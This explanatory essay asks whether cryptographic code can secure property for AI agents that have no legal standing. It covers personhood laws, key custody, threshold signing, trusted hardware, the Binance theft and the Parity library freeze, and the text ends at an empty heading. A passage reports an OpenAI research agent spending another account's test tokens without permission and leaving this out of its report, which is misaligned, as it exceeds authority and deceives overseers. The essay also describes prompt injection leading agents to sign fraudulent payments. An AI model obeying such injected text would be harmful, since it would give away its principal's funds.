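# Can code secure property for AI agents where courts do not?

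## How property can exist without a court

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and can act on outside systems, including by making payments. An agent with a cryptocurrency address can receive, keep and spend money without a bank account in anyone's name, but legal systems do not treat it as the owner of that money. If the money disappears, the agent cannot sue or call the police in its own name, as a person or company could. This makes its holdings vulnerable to expropriation, which is the taking of an asset from its holder without consent by a state, a stronger party or a majority.

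The usual proposal for securing property without courts is to use code, meaning cryptographic keys and programs that release an asset only when certain conditions hold. Economists and lawyers have studied for decades how merchants protect their bargains and goods where courts are absent, slow or hostile. Since a 2008 paper proposed Bitcoin, some of them have asked how far software can provide the same protection for digital assets.

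### Control, title and restraint

Ownership usually combines control of an asset, legal title to it, and restraint by everyone else. Control is the practical power to use the asset, pass it on and keep others away from it. Title is a claim that a court will recognise. Restraint means that other people leave the asset alone, whether from fear of the police, habit or decency. A person can easily have some of these without the others. A bicycle thief has control but no title. Someone who leaves a coat on a café chair while ordering at the counter keeps title, gives up control for a few minutes, and relies entirely on the restraint of strangers.

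Lawyers who deal with digital assets already separate control from title. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules of private law, published principles on digital assets in 2023. *Property Without Law*, by Bechtold, Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues, quotes their definition of control as the exclusive ability to keep others from substantially all the benefit of the asset, the ability to obtain that benefit oneself, and the exclusive ability to transfer these abilities to someone else. UNIDROIT treats control as a matter of fact, so a thief or a piece of software can have it, regardless of how a court would later rule.

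For example, a small company might run an AI agent on a rented server and let it accept programming jobs. The company is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. A customer pays the agent 1,000 units of a dollar stablecoin, a token meant to keep the value of one dollar and usually redeemable from the company that issues it. The tokens go to an address whose private key the agent generated. Whoever holds this secret number can authorise transfers from the address.

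The developer of the underlying model can take the money without ever seeing the key. An update to the model, or a line in its standing instructions, can make the agent put a different address on the invoice before the customer pays, or sign the balance away later. The hosting company can copy the key from the server's memory or disk. It can also switch the machine off, which leaves the tokens in place but out of everyone's reach if there is no other copy of the key.

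An agent's token balance is an entry in a program that the token's issuer wrote, and the large stablecoin issuers build in a function that blocks an address. A state needs no technical access, since it can order the issuer, the host or the company to act and punish them if they refuse. A rival agent has none of these powers, so it has to steal the first agent's key, trick that agent into signing a payment it does not owe, or find a mistake in a program that holds the tokens.

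The company itself is missing from this list of takers. When it collects the 1,000 dollars it is, legally, collecting its own money.

### Who owns what an agent earns

In law, the 1,000 dollars belong to a person, a company or nobody. Nothing about software prevents the law from changing this. Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that, on the dominant theory, a legal person is an entity with legal rights or duties, so almost anything could be one. Corporations, ships and municipalities already are, but AI systems are not because no legislature or court has made them legal persons.

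Some American states have turned this default into a prohibition. Idaho was first, in 2022. The section of the Idaho Code headed *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects, but does not change the status of existing corporations. Utah followed with a chapter of the Utah Code, *Legal Personhood* (2024), in force since 1 May 2024. It forbids courts, legislative bodies and rule-making agencies in the state to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, and defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of any other person. Those rights include owning things, so a Utah judge could not find that an agent owned its earnings. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged the Utah law as a breach of the separation of powers; the case was pending in June 2026, according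 to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

Counts of laws against AI personhood differ, mostly because people count different things. Folha de Pernambuco's *Casamento com inteligência artificial entra na mira de parlamentares republicanos nos EUA*, relaying a WIRED survey, reports 23 bills since 2022 and four states where they passed: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Liebman counts only Idaho and Utah. North Dakota's legislators cut the prohibition from their 2023 bill before passing it, leaving a general definition of "person" for reading the state's statutes. Tennessee's act is also a definition. According to the summary in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), the act excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, and it became a public chapter on 28 April 2026.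 In Oklahoma, a bill against AI personhood passed the House by 94 votes to 2. It then stalled in the Senate, as High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported.

Ohio's pending bill, the General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, matters most here because it explicitly addresses property. Under it, the state would not recognise AI systems as capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property", including financial accounts and digital assets. Everything an AI system generates or manages would go to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". In the example, this could be the developer, the company or perhaps the host, and the bill has no rule for choosing among them. The word "controlling" is also odd, because an agent in Columbus with the only copy of a key would still have control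 even if the legislature refused to recognise it.

The bill has not passed. Its sponsor, Thad Claggett, also chairs the House technology committee, and in November 2026 he told a local station that none of the AI bills before the committee was ready for a vote. Lawmakers had until mid-December to pass them. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* does not give bill numbers, but it lists a measure against AI marriage, which fits House Bill 469.

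An obvious workaround is for a company to hold title while an agent runs it. Liebman notes that the legal scholar Linda Halsey argues Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of corporations that AI operates. Ohio's bill would largely block this workaround by barring AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers. If a human has to hold those posts, that human can empty the company's account.

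The law gives the money some protection even though the agent has no title to it. If the company owns the 1,000 dollars and a rival's operator steals them, the company can go to court. This does not help the agent when the company itself takes the money. An agent whose operator has dissolved or walked away has even less protection. If the tokens then belong to nobody, the general common-law rule is that the first person to take possession of them becomes their owner. Proposals to give AI systems legal rights would change this, but none is in force.

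### One transfer, from signature to confirmation

A blockchain is a shared record of balances and programs that many computers keep under common rules. Suppose the agent has tokens on Ethereum, the first blockchain to make programmable transfers practical, and wants to spend 200 of them on computing time.

The agent's private key is a whole number *k*, which its software picked at random from roughly 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. From *k* the software computes a public key, *K* = *k* × *G*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, the same for all users. The multiplication means adding *k* copies of *G* together by a special rule. Computing *K* from *k* takes a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way to recover *k* from *K* on an ordinary computer. A hash function, which reduces data of any length to a short fingerprint, turns *K* into the agent's address.

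To pay, the agent writes a short message containing the address of the stablecoin's program, the provider's address, the amount of 200, the highest fee the agent will pay, and a running number that stops anyone from submitting the same payment twice. The agent then signs the message with *k*. The signature is a pair of numbers that anyone can check against the agent's address and that, as far as anyone knows, only a holder of *k* can produce. It is valid only for that message, so if someone changes 200 to 1,000 along the way, the check fails.

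The message then passes from computer to computer across the network. It reaches a validator, a computer operator that proposes and confirms new entries, who gathers it with other transactions into a block. Each block contains the hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry would break every later link. Other validators run the same transactions and vote for the block if they get the same result. On Ethereum, validators must lock up a deposit to take part, and they lose some or all of it if they vote for two conflicting histories. (Bitcoin has no deposits. Its operators compete to solve puzzles that require computing power.) Within minutes, the payment usually has enough votes to count as final. To undo it within the rules, validators with at least a third of all the deposited money would have to vote both ways and lose that money. Operators can also change the rules, which is called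 a fork.

The stablecoin is a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them when its conditions are met. Its core is a table of addresses and balances. The payment only changes entries in this table, lowering the agent's balance from 1,000 to 800 and raising the provider's by 200. Nobody checks who or what holds the key *k*, so an agent can use the system without legal standing, and a thief can use it with a stolen key.

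### Property without law

A key gives its holder control over an asset only until the holder passes the asset on. A property right lasts longer because it "runs with the asset", binding everyone who later comes into contact with it, whereas a contract binds only the people who made it. In return, the state limits property rights to a short, closed list, a rule called *numerus clausus*, and requires some form of public notice for many of them. Bechtold and colleagues, four professors of law and economics, argue that private parties can now bind later holders in the same way without keeping to the state's list. Their essay does not discuss AI agents, but the mechanism it describes works the same for a seller with no legal standing.

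Property without a court has three building blocks. A ledger with a consensus protocol records who holds what and lets anyone verify it, as a land registry does. A smart contract carries out promises of the form "if x, then y". The contract acts on a token, which is either an asset that exists only on the blockchain or a digital stand-in for something outside it. The original owner writes two clauses into the first sale. The first sets out the right, and the second obliges the buyer to include both clauses in any resale. If the contract is on paper and the first buyer leaves out the second clause, the next buyer takes the asset free of it, and the original owner has only a claim for damages against the first buyer. When the program that transfers the token also transfers the clauses, the first buyer cannot leave them out.

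Artists' resale royalties show the difference. In the European Union, an artist receives a share of the price whenever certain works are resold. The rate falls from 4 per cent on the portion of the price up to 50,000 euros to 0.25 per cent on the portion above 500,000, and the total royalty is capped at 12,500 euros. The artist cannot waive this right. American artists have no such right and can only write a royalty into a contract, which later buyers can escape. OpenSea, once the largest marketplace for NFTs (tokens that each stand for a single unique item), offered them another option, a standard contract that sent a royalty to the artist's address at every resale, at a rate the artist chose.

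Bechtold and colleagues see the job of property law as deciding between incompatible contracts. The standard case is a seller who sells one thing to two buyers. Bitcoin's inventor set out to solve a similar problem, in which someone spends the same coin twice, and a blockchain settles it by fixing which transaction came first. Putting a contract into code can also affect people who never signed it. In an article on finance, Bechtold, Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues describe a borrower who has promised not to pay dividends while its debts are high. If the borrower breaks that promise under an ordinary loan, the lender can demand early repayment but cannot recover the dividends from the shareholders. If the shares are tokens and the promise is code, the code blocks the dividend payment.

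Code can imitate part of company law. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its rules and its treasury in smart contracts. A member's personal creditors can seize the member's token, but they cannot force the treasury to pay out, a protection that normally comes only with a registered entity. But courts tend to treat the members as partners with unlimited liability for the organisation's debts, which is a serious threat to a human who owns a house and would be less of one to an agent with no assets outside the blockchain.

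*On-Chain Asset Partitioning and the Future of Property without (Organizational) Law*, a blog post, calls the imitation "watertight", but the longer essay by the same authors gives good reason to doubt that. Within months of the royalty contract's launch in 2021, buyers had found that they could lock an NFT inside a new token that carried no royalty clause and sell the new token on a marketplace without fees. The old token never moved, so the clause never took effect. It was supposed to bind strangers, but these buyers avoided it without breaking any code. OpenSea stopped collecting royalties and retired the contract in February 2024, which the essay also attributes to the slump in the NFT market and action by the American securities regulator. A newer standard lets the artist block marketplaces that do not charge royalties, but the essay considers it too early to tell whether it will last.

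Assets that depend on something outside the blockchain are even less secure. A contract that depends on the price of gold needs an oracle, a service that reports outside facts to it, and the contract will act on whatever the oracle reports. In October 2022, an NFT representing a house in Columbia, South Carolina, sold for $175,000. A limited liability company formally owned the house, and the token represented the interest in that company, so the buyer's claim to the building still depended on ordinary law. Bechtold and colleagues also concede that forks can split the record into two rival versions, and that communities "with dubious legitimacy" have then had to decide which holdings survive.

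Their remaining doubts are about the public more than the holder. Nobody has a duty to warn third parties about a right that exists only in code, and a public ledger does not make a complicated contract easier to understand. Code also makes it easy to split an asset among many holders, any of whom may then block its reassembly, and there is no judge to impose a sale at a fair price. Their conclusion is that the state will still have to fill gaps in enforcement and restrain abuses, which is a problem for an agent that also wants protection against the state.

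### Guards, merchants and hostages

People protected property without courts long before computers. The crudest method is force, meaning walls, guards and the threat of retaliation. Reputation takes fewer resources. The economist Avner Greif described how the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean, entrusted goods to agents overseas and shared news of cheats by letter, so that an agent who robbed one trader lost the business of all of them. (Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie have disputed this reading and point to evidence that the traders also used courts.) Lisa Bernstein found a more formal version among New York's diamond dealers, whose association runs its own arbitration and can expel a member who ignores a ruling. Oliver Williamson analysed hostages, by which he meant anything of value that one side hands over and will lose if it breaks its word.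 He observed that the best hostage is precious to the giver and nearly worthless to the holder, who is then not tempted to keep it.

Code uses versions of all of these. A private key is a kind of strongbox, and a deposit that a smart contract destroys after a breach is close to Williamson's ideal hostage, because nobody gains by taking it. Reputation works less well for AI agents, since one that has cheated can easily open a new address, while a diamond dealer who cheats can still be recognized by other dealers.

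The older devices mostly restrained partners and rivals who stood on roughly the same footing as the owner. Only some of those who might take an agent's property fit that description. A rival agent that lacks the key always fails the signature check. But the developer can change what the agent will sign, the host can read the key, the issuer can block the entry in the table, and the state can give orders to all of them.

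## Custody of keys by a software owner

People who keep cryptocurrency outside an exchange usually store the key somewhere physical. Many write it down as a recovery phrase, a list of twelve or twenty-four ordinary words from which wallet software can recompute the key, and lock the paper in a safe. Others buy a hardware wallet, a small device that stores the key and signs a transaction only after someone presses a button. A few memorise the phrase. Each method depends on keeping the key or phrase where other people cannot easily get it, whether in a safe, on a device or in the owner's memory.

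An AI agent has nowhere private to keep a key. Everything it remembers is data on a computer usually run by somebody else, who can read it without the agent noticing. Encrypting the key doesn't solve this, because the agent needs a password to decrypt it, and that password has to be stored on the same machine or supplied from outside whenever the agent starts.

The operator can also copy the agent. Both copies then hold the same key, and the blockchain accepts a signature from either. One copy can lock the other out only by moving the tokens to a new address first. Unlike someone trying to rob a human, the operator can test a thousand different messages on a private copy and send the original only the one that got the copy to sign. If the agent grows suspicious halfway through a conversation, the operator can restore an earlier saved state and start again with an agent that has forgotten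 the exchange.

In *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, Algithami (2026) calls a private key a bearer asset, which makes it more like a banknote than a password. A company that connects software to an ordinary web service can issue a credential that covers a few actions and cancel it later, but a private key controls everything at its address and nobody can cancel it.

### A key in the agent's files

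In the simplest arrangement, the agent's software generates a key, saves it in a file, and signs a payment whenever the model outputs a payment instruction. The programming agent described earlier works this way, so its host can copy the key or switch the machine off, and its developer can change what it signs. A principal with a login to the server can also copy the file, as can an intruder who breaks into the server. Any one of them can take the whole balance in a single transaction, and the host can make the money permanently unspendable by deleting the file if there is no other copy.

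The agent can also give the key away on its own. Owockibot, an experimental agent set up by Kevin Owocki, a co-founder of the crypto funding platform Gitcoin, published its own private key and lost about $2,100. Anyone who read the key could take the money, and nothing in the arrangement would have limited the loss if the wallet had held more.

In June 2026 a research model at OpenAI searched for crypto keys that were already public. The company had asked it to update a crypto trading app and get the app's code running on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose tokens have no market value. Publishing a contract on Sepolia still costs a fee, but according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026), the instructions included neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend tokens. After failing to get free test tokens from developer services, the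 model wrote a script that checked 362 addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases, found one with enough tokens, and paid the fees from that account.

In its logs, the model considered whether it had permission and decided that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens were worthless. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* identifies the model as a GPT-5.6 Sol in internal training and adds that it also treated the tokens as "abandoned". The model's final report omitted the spending, and OpenAI discovered it only on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs. The company concluded that the model had substituted its own estimate of the harm for the account holder's permission.

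The money had no real value and anyone could look up the phrase that protected it, so the incident is poor evidence that the model would have emptied a real wallet. It is better evidence about the model's restraint, because the model looked for funds that nobody seemed to be guarding and treated "abandoned" as reason enough to spend them. An agent's savings would look abandoned in the same way if its operator had dissolved.

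### A wallet with a human's spending limits

Coinbase, an American crypto exchange, released Agentic Wallets in February 2026 to keep the key away from the agent. Coinbase holds the key on its own protected servers, and the agent sends requests to Coinbase. A human limits how much the agent can spend per transaction and per session, and Coinbase signs only within those limits. Algithami's survey distinguishes this pattern, delegated execution, from autonomous signing, in which the agent signs for itself.

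Spending limits work well against outsiders. Suppose the programming agent has 800 tokens left and can spend at most 50 a day. A fraudster who gets it to pay false invoices for a week takes 350 tokens instead of 800. He would have all 800 after sixteen days, so how much the limit saves depends on how soon the human who set it notices the fraud. An agent that never sees the key also cannot publish it, which would have saved Owockibot.

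The principal and Coinbase can both still take the money. The principal can raise the limit and tell the agent to transfer all the funds to the principal. Coinbase can sign a transfer without a request from the agent, and a court can order it to do so. Either can also block spending at any time, the principal by setting the limit to zero and Coinbase by refusing to sign. If Coinbase lost the key or shut the service without returning the funds, the tokens would be out of reach. This arrangement is sensible for a company that wants to limit what its software spends, but it does not suit an agent that wants to keep property of its own.

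### Threshold signing

Threshold signing divides the power to sign among several parties, each holding a share of the key, and a set number of them must cooperate to sign. In a 2-of-3 arrangement, any two of the three shares are enough. The usual way to make the shares comes from a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not.

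Suppose the secret key is 5, though a real one can have 78 digits. The line *y* = 5 + 3*x* has a randomly chosen slope, here 3, and its height at *x* = 0 is the key. The three parties get the heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Together, the parties with 8 and 11 can see that the line climbs 3 at each step, so it must have started at 5. The party with 8 cannot work out the key alone, because every possible key has a line that passes through its point. Real schemes do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a huge prime number, so that a single share does not even narrow the range of possible keys.

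If the parties had to rebuild the key each time they signed, whoever rebuilt it could steal it. Threshold signing lets them sign without rebuilding it. The first two parties would recover the key as 2 × 8 − 11 = 5, which is a weighted sum of their shares. Each party can therefore apply its weight to its own piece of a signature, and the pieces add up to a valid signature under the full key. Some types of signature need little more than this, but the type that ordinary Ethereum accounts use needs several more rounds of messages. If the parties also create their shares jointly, the whole key never exists on any machine.

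An agent, its principal, and a company that co-signs payments for a fee could each hold one share of a key. The host would also have the agent's share, because it is on the host's server.

| Shares that cooperate | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Agent (or its host) and principal | Move all the funds, even if the signing company objects |
| Agent (or its host) and signing company | Move all the funds, even if the principal objects |
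| Principal and signing company | Move all the funds without the agent |
| Any one share alone | Neither move the funds nor stop the other two |

In a 2-of-3 arrangement, any two parties can move the money or block a payment by refusing to sign, and losing any two shares makes the funds unrecoverable. In general, with *n* shares and a threshold of *t*, it takes *t* shares to move the money and *n* − *t* + 1 to block it. A 3-of-3 arrangement makes theft harder, but any one party can refuse to sign until the others meet its demands, and a single hard disk failure can make the funds unrecoverable. In a 1-of-3 arrangement, any party can take all the funds without the others.

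The formula is based on the number of shares, but security depends on how many separate people a thief has to corrupt or defeat. If the principal also runs the server, it has two of the three shares and can take the money at any time. An agent might try to avoid relying on humans by giving the three shares to three copies of itself. If the copies all run on one cloud service, the host has all three shares. Using three different services protects better against the hosts, but the copies still run the same model, so one update from the developer can compromise all of them, and a message that fools one will probably fool the others. A state can also order two companies in its territory to cooperate as easily as it can order one.

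### Keys sealed in hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor designed to run a program while keeping the program's secrets from the machine's owner. Intel and AMD sell server chips with this feature, which is the only serious attempt to keep a key from the host.

The host loads the agent's program into the protected area, and the processor computes a hash of it, the program's "measurement". From then on the processor encrypts whatever the program writes to memory, so the host's operating system sees only scrambled data. The program picks a private key at random inside the protected area and works out the matching address. It then requests a remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which program it is running. The statement contains the measurement and, here, the new address, and the processor signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches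 for. A customer can check the manufacturer's certificate, compare the measurement with a hash of the published program, and conclude that only this program can sign for the address. (Agents can use the same statement to prove to each other what program they run.)

A program needs its key again after a restart, so it stores the key on disk in a form that only the processor can decrypt. Someone has to decide in advance which programs may request decryption, and Intel's SGX offers two main options. If only the identical program can request it, every update, even a security fix, loses access to the money unless the old version first transfers it to the new one. If any program from the same developer can request it, the developer can release a version that sends the developer the balance. An agent that plans to exist for decades will need updates, so it cannot avoid this choice.

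*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design about an invented Ethereum standard from 2035, calls an agent with a sealed key "sovereign". Hu and Fangting write that nobody, not even the person who deployed the agent, can extract the key, look at the agent's state or sign in its place. Their real-world example is Spore.fun, which launched in 2024 on a blockchain secured with trusted hardware. Its agents are language models with their own wallets and social media accounts. They issue tokens to pay for their computing, and they breed successors. An earlier study of Spore.fun found that some agents survived market pressure while others died out, and that the behaviour of their descendants diverged.

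So the arrangement can run with real money. It is harder to judge from Spore.fun whether the seal holds against a determined attacker, because agents there could go broke well before anyone had a reason to attack the chip. The agents Hu and Fangting describe are also less sovereign than the label suggests. In the usual setup, a principal holds "owner keys", sets the agent's objective and collects the surplus, and so does not need to break any hardware to control the agent. Hu and Fangting also note that agents buy inference, the running of the model, from outside networks. If that computation happens outside the protected area, whoever runs it can dictate the model's answer about whether to pay.

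In 2025 academic researchers published three physical attacks on trusted hardware, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a device placed between a processor and its memory. The parts cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for the others. With WireTap and TEE.fail, the researchers extracted keys that processors use to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can run an agent's program without protection, read everything in it, and still show customers a valid attestation that the program is sealed. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand attackers with this kind of physical access.

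That is a fair answer for a bank that rents servers and worries about other tenants or a dishonest administrator working remotely. It does not help an agent much, because the host has physical access to the machine and is one of the main parties the agent needs protection from.

Still, far fewer parties can take a sealed key than a key stored in a file. They include a host with the right equipment and skill, whoever controls updates, and the manufacturer, which could vouch for a false attestation or be ordered to. The host needs no skill to block the asset, since it can turn off the machine. If only one chip can decrypt the key, the money is lost if that chip breaks. Copying the key to protected areas on other machines solves this, but gives more hosts a chance to attack it. In theory, the strongest design combines the two methods by putting threshold shares in several trusted execution environments,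 on chips from different makers and with hosts in different countries.

### How the attackers took 6.34 billion dollars from Binance

On 29 October 2026 attackers took about 6.34 billion dollars in tokens from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, and the attackers apparently never had one of Binance's keys. (Estimates of the total differ. The National gives a figure of 5.9 billion from the analytics firm Chainalysis, and another firm, Elliptic, arrives at 6.43 billion.)

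An exchange keeps some of its customers' tokens offline in cold storage and the rest in hot wallets, which stay online so that withdrawals go out quickly. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* describes the system that guards the hot wallets. A signing service checks each withdrawal request against the exchange's policies and then signs it with the wallet's key. Someone who controls the signing service can therefore move the money without seeing the key.

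The attack took months. In June an engineer on Binance's wallet team searched online for an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered installer for Homebrew, a common program for setting up developer software. Binance's security staff noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials stored on the old one. By then the attackers knew the engineer's role and who the engineer's colleagues were, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), which relied on Binance's first account of the incident.

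In September the attackers targeted another engineer with a fake job offer. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) has the fullest account. They contacted the engineer through a genuine recruitment platform, and the supposed interviewer built trust on a video call by sharing social media accounts with personal photos and videos. In a second interview, the "chief executive" of the invented company told the engineer to download a programming test onto a work computer. Setting up the test ran hidden malware that Binance's security software did not recognise. On 20 October the attackers used this computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two more engineers. One of those machines held a credential for deploying containers, which are packaged programs that run inside the company's systems. Binance has not explained exactly what the AI tool let the attackers do.

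Meanwhile, from 28 October, the thieves funded a new wallet with small sums from Tornado Cash, a service that hides where tokens came from. They wrote a program of about 130 lines that empties a wallet on command and tested it on three wallets of their own, the last time about four hours before the theft. Anyone who knew where to look could have seen all of this on public blockchains.

On the evening of 29 October, the attackers used the stolen credential to start a container and ran a script that reached the signing service. The payments were ordinary ones with valid signatures, and the first left at 20:05 UTC. Within four minutes, five wallets had sent 233.46 million XRP, worth about 296 million dollars, to a single address. The attackers then moved tokens on Solana and Optimism, 18,270 bitcoins worth around 1.47 billion dollars, and 612.7 million of the dollar stablecoin USDT on the Tron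 blockchain.

The biggest Ethereum wallet, Binance 14, held 64 different assets. Emptying it payment by payment would have taken 64 signatures, each another chance for someone to notice. Since May 2025, an upgrade called EIP-7702 has allowed the holder of an ordinary Ethereum address to sign a permission that lets a program act for the address from then on. The permission must contain the address's current running number, which also stops anyone from submitting a payment twice. Binance 14 was paying out withdrawals so quickly that the attackers could not know what the number would be when their permission arrived, so they got the signing service to sign fifty permissions with consecutive numbers. One matched, and the network ignored the other forty-nine. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, compares this to a company signing fifty copies of a form that adds a stranger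 to its bank account, each with a different upcoming cheque number.

This cost about 15 dollars in network fees, according to The Straits Times' *Hackers paid US$15 to drain US$2.5b from Binance in one hit*. About three and a half minutes later, a single transaction took roughly 2.5 billion dollars out of the wallet, leaving exactly one ether.

Binance stopped withdrawals, but the permission was recorded on Ethereum, so switching off Binance's own systems could not cancel it. Binance also had a second account that held USDC, another dollar stablecoin, with a rule that only Binance 14 could move its contents. The rule worked as designed, but the attackers could now act as Binance 14, so they moved 823 million dollars out of the account. Customers' deposits kept flowing into Binance 14, and the attackers swept the wallet four more times. In total they took about 3.6 billion dollars through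 that one permission.

Binance was already using threshold signing, but it did not prevent the unauthorised transfers. Mynavi News reports that it also slowed the defence. Cancelling the permission required a new signature from the wallet, and because Binance had divided the key among several parties, staff could not sign immediately with a single key. They had to follow a special revocation procedure, which they finished at 00:10 UTC, almost four hours after the permission took effect. The last unauthorised transfer had gone through shortly before midnight, according to Fakti.bg.

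Blockchain records support Binance's statement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft*, that it had found "no evidence of any wallet private key leak", though the statement deserves some suspicion because Binance has an obvious interest in saying its keys are safe. The analytics firm TRM Labs pointed out that the Ethereum permission alone might have come from tricking an employee, but that Binance wallets on nine other blockchains were sending out normal signed payments in the same period. A second Ethereum wallet, Binance 16, which has its own key, sent the attackers 28,000 ether 24 seconds after the big sweep, in between small customer withdrawals. A thief would have needed many keys to make these payments, but access to the signing service alone would have been enough. The findings are preliminary, and Binance has promised an independent review.

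The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. Binance said that about 2.85 billion dollars had been frozen or intercepted, with help from stablecoin issuers and the security council of the Arbitrum blockchain. It also said that by 31 October it had used its own money to replace 98 per cent of the affected tokens. Its customers never held keys to these wallets. As The National noted while withdrawals were suspended, they had a claim on Binance. They lost nothing because Binance chose to honour that claim and could afford to. An agent that keeps its own key has no such company to cover its losses.

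### Protecting the decision to sign

Protecting a key from theft does not stop an attacker from getting it to sign a transaction. Binance had split its keys, but the attackers targeted the system that decides what the keys sign. In a similar theft in February 2025, the exchange Bybit lost 1.46 billion dollars from a cold wallet through a compromised signing interface, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026*. The keys were offline and people had to approve the transaction, but they approved it because their screen showed something harmless. According to Donnelly, the exchange Bitget lost 387 million dollars in September 2026 in the same way as Binance.

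An AI agent's model makes its decisions, and an attacker can reach the model with text. An email, a web page or an invoice can contain instructions that the model follows as though its principal had written them. This is called prompt injection, and Algithami's survey lists it among the main threats to agents that make payments, alongside stolen keys. Trusted hardware does not prevent it. The key stays secret and the attestation correctly confirms that the right program is running, but the chip still signs the fraudulent payment. Threshold signing helps only if the other signers check the payment themselves instead of signing whatever the agent sends them.

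Algithami proposes that agents state the purpose of each transaction in a fixed format, and that a separate check compare it with a written policy and record the result. Such a check could have caught the fifty permissions, since there is ordinarily no reason to give an unknown program control of a wallet that pays out customer withdrawals. Binance has now introduced stricter rules for such permissions, an emergency procedure for revoking them, and more checks on individual transactions. But a check that runs on a computer can be compromised like the signing service, and if the checker uses the same model as the agent, the same message may well get past both.

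A limit on the speed of withdrawals is harder to get around. Most of the money stolen from Binance left in about twenty minutes. Suppose a smart contract held an owner's tokens and released at most 2 per cent of them a day, no matter who signed. A thief who got into the signing system for twenty minutes could then take only 2 per cent, and the owner would have time to notice and move control to a new key, if the contract allowed that. An exchange could not work this way, because its customers expect to withdraw immediately, but an agent that saves for decades could. Its savings would then depend on whether the contract's code is correct.

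## Faulty contract code and automated attackers

A programmer who wants to limit withdrawals from the agent's savings to 2 per cent a day has to write that limit as exact instructions, and can easily leave something out. If the program compares each withdrawal with the limit but never adds up the day's withdrawals, someone who steals the key can take 2 per cent again and again until almost nothing is left. Validators accept each withdrawal as valid because they check only whether the code permits it, and nothing on the blockchain records what the programmer meant.

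A judge can correct a paper contract that misstates what both sides agreed, and can sometimes stop one side from profiting from an obvious slip. If a validator tried to do the same for a contract in code, the other validators would reject its result. So an owner can lose everything to a faulty contract even if the key stays secret and nobody breaks the network's rules.

### The Parity library

In July 2017 a thief took about 30 million dollars in ether from wallets designed by Parity, a company that wrote one of the main programs for running Ethereum. These were multi-signature wallets, smart contracts that pay out only when several people have each signed with their own key. Parity published a corrected version of the code on 20 July.

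Each customer's wallet was a contract that held ether but had very little code. Publishing code on Ethereum requires a fee, and Qureshi explains that programmers save money by publishing shared code once, as a library that other contracts can use. When the owners of a Parity wallet wanted to make a payment, their wallet passed the request to the library, which contained the rules for handling it.

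Parity had made the library by copying and modifying the code of a complete wallet, according to Coin Bureau. It therefore still had two functions that made sense only in a wallet. One appointed the owner, and anyone could use it until an owner existed. The other let the owner destroy the contract to retire an old wallet. Nobody had appointed an owner for the library itself.

A user of the code-sharing site GitHub noticed this in early August and recommended that Parity fill the position, as the law firm Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* recounts. Parity considered the suggestion a "convenience enhancement" and left it for a routine update.

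According to *Parity Multisig Wallet Bug Locks 513k ETH* (2017), a user called devops199 became the library's sole owner at 14:33 UTC on 6 November and destroyed it at 15:25. The user reported the event on Parity's GitHub page half an hour later, and Parity warned the public at 19:51.

The incident, which may have been an accident, locked 513,774.16 ether, worth about 160 million dollars at the time, in 584 wallets. Polkadot, a blockchain project of Parity's founder Gavin Wood, had 98 million dollars in them. The ledger still showed the ether at the wallets' addresses and the owners still had their keys, but the wallets passed every request to a program that no longer existed. Each wallet had the library's address written into it permanently, so the owners could not switch to a new copy. Devops199 had gained nothing, so there was no stolen money to trace or freeze and no thief to bargain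 with.

Only a change to Ethereum itself could free the ether. In April 2018 Afri Schoedon, who worked for Parity, submitted EIP-999, a proposal to put a corrected library at the old address. The change would not have taken ether from anyone. Opponents objected to rewriting the ledger to benefit a company that had made a mistake, and many feared another split like the one in 2016, when Ethereum's operators reversed a theft made possible by faulty code in an investment fund called The DAO. In an informal poll weighted by ether, about 55 per cent of the vote was against the proposal and 39 per cent in favour. Parity said it did not intend to split the chain, and the proposal lapsed.

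Parity admitted that it could have avoided the freeze by leaving out the function that destroyed the library, according to Finance Magnates' *Parity*. Since an upgrade in March 2024, an established Ethereum contract can no longer delete its own code, so exactly the same failure cannot happen again. Other mistakes, such as a withdrawal function that always fails, can still freeze funds.

### Balancer, and how much code faults cost

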